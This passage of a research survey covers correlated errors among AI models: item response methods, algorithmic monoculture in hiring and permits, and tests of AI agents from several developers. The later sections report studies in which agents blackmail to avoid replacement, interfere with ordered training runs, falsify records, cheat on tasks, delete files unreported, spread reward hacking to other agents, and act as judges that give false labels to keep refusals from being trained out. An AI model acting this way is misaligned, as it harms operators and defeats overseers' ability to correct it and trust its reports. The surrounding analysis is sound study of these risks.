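- θⱼ is the model's ability. (Eckhardt and Lee used the same letter for the difficulty of an input.)
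- dᵢ describes the question's difficulty. In this version a higher value means an easier question.
- aᵢ is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.
- Φ, again the cumulative normal distribution, turns the sum in brackets into a probability.

A model with an ability of 1 has a 98% chance of correctly answering a question with a = 1 and d = 1, but only a 50% chance if d is −1. Once these values are fixed, the null model assumes that the models' results on the question are independent.

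A computer estimates all the values together by finding those that best fit the observed answers. The estimates use no outside information about difficulty, so a hard question is one that many of the models miss. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) applied a simpler version that omits discrimination to 12 recent models on a test of commonsense reasoning. The ability estimates ranked the models in almost the same order as their raw scores, with Claude Opus 4.7 first.

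The same paper measured shared failure without adjusting for model ability or question difficulty. It divided the number of questions that both models failed by the number that at least one failed, and reported high overlap among weaker open models. Some of this overlap would occur even if the models failed independently, because weaker models share more failures by chance. If all questions are equally hard, two independent models have an overlap of about 5% when each fails 10% of the time, and about 33% when each fails half the time.

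Jo and colleagues instead subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result. For example, if a model had a predicted 90% chance of being right but was wrong, its residual was −0.9. They then calculated the correlation between two models' residuals across all questions. A positive correlation means the models succeed and fail together more often than their abilities and the questions' difficulty predict.

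### Allowing for difficulty

The first experiment covered 72 models on Helm and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item so that the analysis would reflect which wrong option a model chose. A model gets an item right by choosing the option if it is correct, or by not choosing it if it is wrong. A tempting wrong option therefore counts as a difficult item.

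They compared four null models: the two earlier baselines, an item response model in which every item is equally difficult, and the full model, which lets difficulty vary. Positive correlation was widespread under the first three. The correlations shrank substantially under the full model, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Treating each question as a single item gave similar results.

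The adjustment for question difficulty partly produces the near-zero average correlation, so that average is weak evidence that the models were nearly independent. When most models miss a question, the method rates it as hard and predicts that most models will miss it, so the positive and negative residuals on each question nearly cancel out. The average correlation across all pairs then has to be close to zero or slightly negative, whatever made the models fail. The adjusted correlations can show that some pairs are more alike than others, but they are little help in measuring how alike the average pair is.

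### When similar models define what is hard

In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues kept the full null model and varied which models they included. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, the correlations between them looked like noise, although all 40 worked in the same way. They then added the two other types of model and 25 artificial models whose successes were independent random draws. As the group became more varied, the forests' shared behaviour became visible.

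The same thing happened with OpenAI's models on Helm. They seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, but more correlated as other companies' models were added.

When only similar models are compared, a question they all get wrong looks like a hard question. In the extreme case, ten identical copies of one model are either all right or all wrong on every question. The null model can fit this pattern perfectly by treating each question as very easy or very hard, which leaves no correlation to find. Jo and colleagues conclude that shared error is hardest to measure where it is most widespread.

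They also proved that the estimates are more stable when the models and questions are more varied. When the results are uniform, many combinations of model ability and question difficulty can fit them almost equally well. The theorem limits how far apart those combinations can be, and the limit halves when the measure of variety quadruples.

### A null model that explains everything

Jo and colleagues proved that for any pattern of shared success and failure, some null model reproduces it exactly while treating the foundation models as independent on each question. The proof assigns each question a hidden property that lists which models will get it right. Anyone who knew the list would already know every result, so learning that one model failed would tell them nothing more about the others.

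Nobody would use such a null model in practice, but researchers can approach it gradually by using item response models that give each AI model several abilities, such as mathematics and reading, instead of one. As Jo and colleagues raised the number of abilities from one to 64, the remaining correlations shrank towards zero on both leaderboards.

A correlation of zero is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the null model was reasonable. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to decide on theoretical grounds what the null model may explain, compare several reasonable versions, and investigate any differences. Allowing for skill in particular subjects seems fair, but an "ability" that merely separates one developer's models from everyone else's would hide the shared error the researcher is looking for.

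Jo and colleagues followed this advice with a statistical model that gave each AI model two abilities. On Hugging Face, the AI models formed two clusters that matched neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects. The clusters matched the models' developers and families better, so Jo and colleagues concluded that some shared error was real. On Helm, the abilities fell along a single line that closely followed accuracy. That could mean that the models were independent or that they were all too similar for the method to detect what they shared, and the data were not enough to tell which.

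The paper therefore casts more doubt on the size of the earlier estimates than on the existence of shared error. It also does not settle whether stronger models make more similar mistakes, since its experiments compared levels of correlation and did not test how correlation changes with ability.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. For each pair of models, they estimated question difficulty from the other 16 only, which avoids part of the problem because the pair's own mistakes cannot make a question look hard. They also gave more weight to joint failures on easy questions, where two good models should rarely fail together. Some pairs still shared significantly more errors than expected, including pairs within the Llama family. A related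 test of whether models chose the same wrong option linked GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This estimate of dependence can be too low or too high. If the other 16 models share the pair's blind spot, the question looks hard, and the pair's shared errors are attributed to difficulty. But 16 models give only a rough measure of difficulty, and any difficulty they fail to capture will look like dependence between the two models.

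The measure did have some practical value. It correlated at 0.51 with how much a judge model overrated particular models' answers, while a residual correlation similar to the one Jo and colleagues used reached only 0.15. But it hardly improved the accuracy of a panel of three judges. A majority vote was right 84.7% of the time, weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also allowing for shared errors raised it to 88.2%.

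### Independent on each question, dependent overall

The null model that Jo and colleagues used has the same structure as Eckhardt and Lee's. In both, two systems fail independently on any given input, but their failures are dependent across all inputs because some inputs are harder than others.

Ghanem points out that the covariance of two systems' difficulty functions cannot be negative if both rise with the same underlying difficulty, and that it is zero only in special cases. So even when question difficulty explains all the correlation between models' errors in an item response analysis, the models will usually still fail together more often than independence predicts.

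The study of numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, shows how widely the two views can differ. The researchers collected many answers from the same model to the same question. Without any adjustment, the correlation between answers across questions was about 0.91. Subtracting the model's average error on each question across all runs of the experiment left a correlation of up to 0.65, because some models received different prompts in different runs. Subtracting the average within each run instead left a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03, which is what independence would produce. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been independent and free of the shared error on each question.

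### Which figure to use

Testing whether two models share a cause of error, such as distillation or common training data, requires the adjusted figure, which is how many more failures they share than the difficulty of the questions predicts. But people who would be harmed when both models fail need the raw joint failure rate, whatever the cause. For example, if two models wrongly flag someone as a suspect, that person is harmed even if the case was hard.

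The two figures can rank pairs of models in opposite orders. This invented test has 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and the two models in each pair are equally accurate.

| | Models A and B | Models C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions each model gets wrong | 40 | 8 |
| Hard questions each model gets wrong | 100 | 40 |
| Both wrong, predicted from accuracy alone | 20 | 2 |
| Both wrong, predicted from accuracy and difficulty | 52 | 8 |
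| Both wrong, observed | 52 | 20 |
| Adjusted figure: joint failures beyond those predicted from difficulty | 0 | 12 |
| Raw figure: joint failure rate | 5.2% | 2.0% |

Allowing for difficulty, A and B should fail together on 40 × 40 / 800 = 2 easy questions and 100 × 100 / 200 = 50 hard ones. This matches the 52 joint failures observed, so difficulty explains all of them. C and D fail together on 12 more questions than difficulty predicts, so an investigator looking for a common origin should examine that pair. But an operator who needs at least one model to be right should prefer C and D, because they fail together less than half as often as A and B.

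An operator deciding whether to pay for a second model should also compare the joint failure rate with the failure rate of one model alone. B is also wrong in 37% of the cases where A is wrong, and D in 42% of the cases where C is wrong, so the second model catches a slightly smaller share of errors in the safer pair, C and D.

The raw figure, like any failure rate, applies only to the mix of questions used to measure it, so an operator needs to measure joint failures on its own cases.

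The adjusted figure has a deeper problem, because a question can be hard for the models because of something they share. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a small group of qualified people who are missing from several models' training data. Every model may reject them, since nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified applicants. An item response model fitted to the results would classify these people as difficult cases, even though a model trained on better data might classify them easily. Comparing the models with human judges could help to distinguish cases that are hard in themselves from cases that are hard only for these models, but the answer would depend on which judges the researchers chose.

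Cohen and colleagues measure the harm by the chance that all the models are wrong about the same person, which extends the raw figure to more than two models. Correlations between pairs can understate how often this happens, as they did in Chen's mathematics data. But similar models do not necessarily fail together. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely all shut out the same person.

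## Decisions about people: when several models judge the same person

When several organisations use AI to judge people, a mistake their models share can lead all of them to deny the same person a job, a loan or a permit. Most research on this concerns hiring, where a rejected applicant can normally try another employer.

### A better algorithm that leaves employers worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked what happens when competing employers can all use the same ranking algorithm. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or the more accurate algorithm. The two firms' recruiters make independent errors, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get identical rankings. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate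 still available.

Suppose there are three candidates and only the best is worth hiring. Each firm's recruiters rank that person first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the best candidate under the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

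| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.8% chance of hiring the best candidate, down from 44.2% when both relied on recruiters. With a shared ranking, neither firm hires the best candidate if the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 12.4% of the time. With separate recruiters, the firm that hires second judges the remaining candidates independently, and both firms miss the best candidate only 11.6% of the time.

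Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, if two conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each must on average be better than the second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better, on average, when its rival used a less accurate ranking. The trap leaves employers worse off because they end up with weaker staff, but the same number of applicants get jobs either way.

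The loss is usually small. In the example, it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 62% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples include losses of about 4% and about 0.2%, and under another standard ranking model there is no loss. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing in their own interest still get at least half of the best achievable total quality, however many firms and algorithms there are. Their proof assumes, roughly, that every source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. An algorithm that systematically underrates one kind of person can violate that condition, and without it the loss has no fixed limit.

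### The same person rejected everywhere

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people being judged. They defined outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with, and measured it as a ratio:

H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' separate failure rates

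If failures are independent, H should be 1. For example, if three employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, 0.8% of applicants should be rejected by all three. If 4% are, H is 5. Researchers can count either mistakes or rejections as failures, so they can calculate H even when nobody knows who deserved the job.

To test whether shared training data raises H, the researchers trained simple models on credit and census records. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two sets of models had almost identical error rates, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. In the census data, H was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit comparing groups can miss people whom every system fails. Sharing a foundation model had mixed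 effects. Image classifiers built on one shared model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch on a smaller dataset.

Cohen and colleagues describe the danger that a rare group will be missing from shared training data, and the risk can be considerable. If a group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members. If five models each had a separate random sample instead of sharing one, the chance that all five samples missed the group would be only 0.7%. Retraining on the same sample can correct errors caused by randomness in training, but it cannot supply data about the missing group.

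### Twenty employers and twenty models

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The models scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In each simulated market, every employer advertised the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants its model scored highest.

If all 20 employers use the same model, they all interview the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75%. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen model, the share of applicants who got no interview fell to about 20%. That is still about 60 times the roughly 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the employers' decisions were independent.

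That comparison does not show how many of the rejections were mistakes. Twenty perfect assessors would also interview the same quarter of applicants for the same job, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some applicants may have been unsuitable. They also compared the models' scores with human ratings of 450 résumé and job pairs, and found that the models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. This is better evidence of shared error, although any quirk in a human rating would make the models appear wrong in the same direction.

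Another way to separate bias from merit is to change an applicant's apparent identity but not their qualifications. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) did this with ten open models from ten developers, including Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, Baidu's Ernie and Moonshot's Moonlight. Each model repeatedly chose which of two applicants to interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age, and counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other applicant.

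The models excluded 17.3% of applicants. Ten independent coin tosses would exclude about 1%, and the models' base versions, before post-training, excluded 5.6%. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increase to closer agreement about qualifications, which could be an improvement. Age bias had a separate effect. The models excluded 20.1% of applicants who appeared to be over 45 and 14.5% of equally qualified applicants who appeared to be under 35. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training. Post-training is the stage most likely to differ between vendors, yet here it made different vendors' models more alike. The models were fairly small and saw short profiles instead of full résumés, so the rates may differ in real hiring.

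### Real applicants and one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real decisions from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Pymetrics used 555 models to screen for 1,746 positions, which meant that many positions shared a model. A person's game results also usually carried over to any application within the next 330 days.

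Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. If each position had independently turned down 42% of applicants, the average share, only about 0.02% would have got ten negative recommendations. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but people apply to only a few employers. In a simulation of plausible job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere they applied below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

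The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment were close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts little shared failure when all cases are equally hard, whoever makes the decisions. Real applicants vary much more, so human recruiters might also reject some of them everywhere.

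### Why applicants might gain from a shared algorithm

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) argues that a shared algorithm does not necessarily leave more people without a job, and that it can benefit applicants on average. If employers have 500 places and fill them all, 500 people get jobs whether the employers use one algorithm or many. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) adds that even when firms share a ranking, an applicant rejected by one may still be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list.

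Applicants can gain from a shared algorithm because it concentrates offers on the same people. Anyone who scores above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they like best. With separate algorithms, an applicant has several chances to score well, so firms have to raise their cutoffs to avoid hiring too many people. More of the successful applicants then get an offer only from a firm they like less. When Kim and colleagues added competition for places to their simulation, they also found that applicants who got work got the jobs they ranked highest when all employers used one model.

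The argument assumes a fixed number of places, employers that adjust their cutoffs to fill them, applicants who can choose among offers, and a shared algorithm that is as accurate as the separate ones. Even under these assumptions, a strong applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates has no second chance, whereas with many independent algorithms at least one is likely to recognise that person's ability. Peng and Garg's average measures how much people like the jobs they get, so it does not capture how much worse it is to have no job. They also say that their results do not address the spread of racial or social bias.

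Separate algorithms also have a drawback, because they reward people who are able to apply widely. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if employers ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if all employers used the same model.

### Flagging suspects and refusing permits

Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people succeed under separate algorithms if everyone above a fixed score gets a job, but they set this case aside because it assumes that extra jobs appear. Permits and police flags, unlike jobs, often aren't limited in number. An office can give a permit to everyone who meets the standard, and police can flag everyone above a risk score, so the choice of models can change how many people suffer a wrong decision.

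Different models do not always reduce that number. Suppose three offices each wrongly decide against 2% of people.

| A person suffers harm if | All offices use the same model | Offices use independent models |
|---|---|---|
| any office decides against them | 2% | 5.9% |
| at least two offices decide against them | 2% | 0.12% |
| all three offices decide against them | 2% | 0.0008% |

A job applicant who needs only one employer to say yes is in the bottom row. The top row includes someone whom any of three police agencies can detain and someone who needs approval from all three offices to open a shop. Independent models almost triple the risk for people in the top row. Real models' errors partly overlap, so their results would usually fall between the two columns. A second model therefore protects people from wrongful flags only if officials must wait for it to agree before they act.

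Kleinberg and Raghavan's trap does not apply to flagging, because it arises when one firm's hire removes a candidate from the other firm's pool. Two police districts can flag the same person, so a more accurate shared model should reduce errors in both. The benefit that Peng and Garg found also disappears, because people who are flagged don't choose which district questions them. If police can question only 100 people a week, a new model changes who they question but not how many.

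Bommasani, Creel and colleagues consider exclusion most serious when a person has lost every source of work, education or credit. That takes many rejections, but a single refusal can be enough to shut a person out when one state office issues all exit permits. A second model could help on appeal. But if it repeats half of the first model's wrongful refusals, half of the people wrongly refused will lose again, and officials may take the agreement between the models as confirmation that the refusals were right.

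Such errors are also harder to discover than hiring mistakes. If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may do well at another, which is some evidence of the mistake. A person whom police detain to prevent a crime has no similar way to show that the prediction was wrong. To count how often several models reject the same person, auditors need to link that person's results across systems. A government that holds all the records could do this more easily than competing employers could, but outside researchers and the people affected would need its permission. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes every decision, but this still requires someone who has access to the algorithm and is free to report what they find.

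## Tests of AI agents: whether models from different developers misbehave alike

A government that let AI agents handle case files would have to worry about ordinary mistakes and also about misconduct, such as cheating on a task and then reporting success. It would need to know whether a second developer's model would misbehave in the same situations as the first. There is less evidence on this than on wrong answers, because each test is a long simulated job and someone has to judge afterward what the agent did.

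### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published its agentic misalignment tests, which put models from several developers in the same invented situations. In the best-known one, a model faces replacement and has information about an engineer's affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In another scenario, models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert, though Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived".

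At such rates, a second developer's model would have given almost no protection. If one model misbehaves in 96% of runs and another in 79%, both misbehave in at least 75%, no matter how their failures are correlated.

Later Claude models do much better on this test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier failures mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without software tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training from stories about AI characters. Other developers' models probably learned from such stories too.

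Training did not easily remove the behaviour. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

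A low misconduct score on a well-known test is therefore weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. If several developers train against the same published scenarios, all their models may pass, and any misconduct they still share will occur in untested situations.

### What an average cheating rate leaves open

Newer tests show large differences between models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

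OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places, but Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online in a British evaluation that summer. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), says Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and places open models from Nvidia and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. The developer is only a rough guide to how often a model cheats, since two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

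These averages can help a buyer choose one well-behaved model, but they do not show whether two models cheat in the same scenarios. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated 18.6% of the time and Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time. If their cheating were independent, both would cheat about 9.5% of the time when given the same scenario. If Hydrogen cheated only in scenarios where Grok always did, the figure would be 18.6%, and if they cheated in entirely separate scenarios, it would be zero. The published averages are consistent with all three possibilities. They do set an upper limit, because two models cannot both cheat more often than the one that cheats less. In these scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra and any other model would both cheat at most 0.8% of the time.

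Findings that nearly every model cheats don't show whether models cheat on the same tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks, and all but one cheated at least once, which could happen even if no two models cheated on the same task. Explicit instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but some instructions made four of the models cheat more.

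Researchers could measure the overlap by comparing the models task by task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides the full records of agents' runs on another cheating test, which would allow that comparison.

### Counts for separate scenarios

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up the 2025 tests in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which gives some data for individual scenarios. They tested 14 models from six developers, running each model 20 times in each of three simulated workplaces. In the first, an AI laboratory orders a training run that the agent has objected to, and the agent might interfere without permission. In the second, a company founder wants help hiding a payment to himself, and the agent might falsify records. In the third, the agent finds that its employer has published a misleading safety result, and it might leak confidential information.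 The table shows one model from each developer.

| Model | Interfered with the training run | Falsified records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 (11 in secret) | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 (1 in secret) | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with almost every training run but falsified records fairly rarely, and Grok 4.3 did the reverse. Across the 12 models tested in both scenarios, the two counts had a correlation of about −0.14, so a model's behavior in one scenario barely predicted its behavior in the other.

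One reason may be that the scenarios test opposite faults. An agent that interferes with a training run overrides its instructions too readily, while one that falsifies the founder's records follows them too readily. Either fault could harm a ministry. An obedient agent would carry out a minister's orders, but it might also help a corrupt official alter the accounts.

Littlewood and Miller's formula for systems built by different methods gives an estimate of how often a model and its backup would both misbehave, if each scenario counts as one input. By this estimate, Kimi K2.6 would be a worse backup for DeepSeek V4 than Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the two misbehaved about equally often over all three scenarios (Kimi in 28 of 60 runs and Gemini in 26). DeepSeek and Kimi would both misbehave 36% of the time, compared with 23% if their failures were independent. For DeepSeek and Gemini, the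 figures are 23% and 21%. Gemini and Grok would both misbehave 14% of the time, slightly less than the 16% expected if their failures were independent.

Three scenarios are far too few to establish which models make good partners, and these three probably exaggerate the differences between models. Lynch and colleagues searched for misconduct by adjusting each scenario against particular models, so a low count for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would make it misbehave. Twenty runs are also few, since even a count of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 16%.

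Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 12 of its 20 runs of the training scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. When Anthropic researchers suppressed this kind of recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate in the 2025 scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

Models from the same developer can also behave differently. Gemini 3 Flash falsified records in 13 runs, and its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in none. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), a study of misconduct by AI agents, reports that model families also differed in how they misbehaved. GPT models tended to break rules indirectly in scenarios about loyalty and openly in scenarios about self-preservation, while other families showed the opposite tendency. Such differences might help a monitor tell models apart, but every model in that study misbehaved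 in at least 22% of cases.

### Supervisors that share the agent's objection

A second model can also supervise the first, but this works only if the supervisor reports misconduct accurately. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's orders. Some orders concerned experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others a system for monitoring citizens or classifying them politically. The judges had to label whether the agent had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

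In one version of the test, the prompt stated that developers would use this answer to train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude models then gave the false label in 62% to 86% of cases, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 did so in 1% to 14%. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the false label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's false-label rate fell from 74% to 3%, which shows that the expected use of the label was influencing its answer. A stricter definition of the labels reduced the Claude models' rates to between 7% and 23%, partly because several of them declined to give any label.

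An agency that used one model family both to do the work and to supervise it could therefore receive false reports that the models had obeyed. A supervisor from another developer would have done better on these records, but the researchers had chosen refusals that reflect values Claude models often defend. Supervisors from other families might give false reports about different behaviour.

### Dependence that arises during operation

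Agents that start out independent can become dependent when they read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report any task they could not complete.

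Agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could read their teammates' earlier programs and see whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, before the record held any work, 33% of team agents cheated. For a rough calculation, suppose a second agent then reads the first one's program and cheats 94% of the time if it finds an accepted cheat and 4% of the time if it finds honest work. The second agent would cheat 34% of the time overall, almost the same rate as the first. But both would cheat in 31% of cases, compared with 11% if they cheated independently at those rates. An auditor who checked only the average rates would miss this correlation.

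Eckhardt and Lee's theory doesn't cover this dependence. In their theory, two versions still fail independently on any given input, but here one agent's cheating changes what the other does on the same problem.

Some problems may tempt more agents to cheat than others, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time instead of 44%, gpt-4.1 86% instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58% instead of 17%. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After acceptance, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

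Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' work. On one problem, the cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds after a single planted agent cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents. But on a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheat, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the task.

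Five of the six frontier models came from OpenAI, and the 94% figure comes from one of those five. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested models from a wider range of developers and found nearly the opposite ranking. They trained small open models to cheat and showed the resulting programs to other models as examples. After seeing ten examples from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own programs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 77% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

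The two studies used different model versions and different ways of cheating, and such differences can greatly affect the results. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was only 19% when the examples came from a model based on Google's Gemma that cheated in a different way. Neither study shows that one developer's models generally resist bad examples, but Hu and colleagues do show that cheating can pass from one developer's model to another's.

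In the same study, cheating sometimes continued on hard tasks after the original cheating model was gone, because each new agent used the previous one's programs as examples. Replacing a model that cheats may therefore not end the cheating if its successor learns from the old programs. How much cheating carries over seems to depend on what the successor inherits. When Vaid gave a fresh agent a new problem and only its predecessor's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if not. An agent that saw an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time.

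## Tracing what separate model families have in common

The choice of a good backup model depends on why model families share mistakes. If two families learned a mistake from the same web pages, a third company's model that learned from those pages would probably repeat it. If one company trained its model on the other's answers, a buyer can look for a family without that link. Correlations rarely show which cause is responsible. The regression by Kim and colleagues linked shared errors to a common developer and a common base architecture, but two models from one developer usually also share training text and methods.

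### Changing one ingredient at a time

To isolate a cause, researchers can train models that differ in a single ingredient and count the failures each pair shares. They also need pairs that differ only in the random numbers behind the training run, because even two runs of the same recipe fail on slightly different inputs. Suppose every model in an invented experiment fails on 100 of 1,000 questions:

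| What differs between the two models | Failures in common |
|---|---|
| Random numbers only | 80 |
| Random numbers and architecture | 77 |
| Random numbers and training text | 45 |
| All three | 43 |

In this example, changing the training text removes 35 shared failures and changing the architecture removes three. Models that failed independently would share about ten. The 43 that remain when everything differs could come from questions that are hard for any model, or from an ingredient that nobody changed.

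Two studies of image classifiers came close to this design. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) varied a network's architecture, training algorithm and other settings. After each change, the new network's error consistency with the original stayed around 0.7, where 0 means independence and 1 means that both networks always succeed and fail on the same images. If each network gets 30% of images wrong, a score of 0.7 means that each fails on 79% of the images the other fails on. Changing the architecture made hardly more difference than random variation in the hardware. The paper attributes this to many images being either easy for every network or too hard for every network. For a given average failure rate, this pattern gives Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function its highest variance, and therefore produces the most shared failures.

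*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two networks with the same architecture but different training images shared fewer errors than two with different architectures but the same training images. The researchers suspected that image collections contain shortcuts that any sufficiently flexible network will learn. For example, if cows nearly always stand on grass in the images, a network can learn to identify cows by the grass.

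For image classifiers, there is causal evidence that training data matter more than architecture. This is harder to test in language models because pre-training is so expensive that researchers can vary the data and architecture only in small models.

### Web text and purchased data

When many web pages repeat a false claim or leave out the same facts, every model that learns from those pages can acquire the same fault. In the credit and census experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing training data caused simple models to fail the same people. For large language models, the evidence that shared data causes shared failures is mostly correlational.

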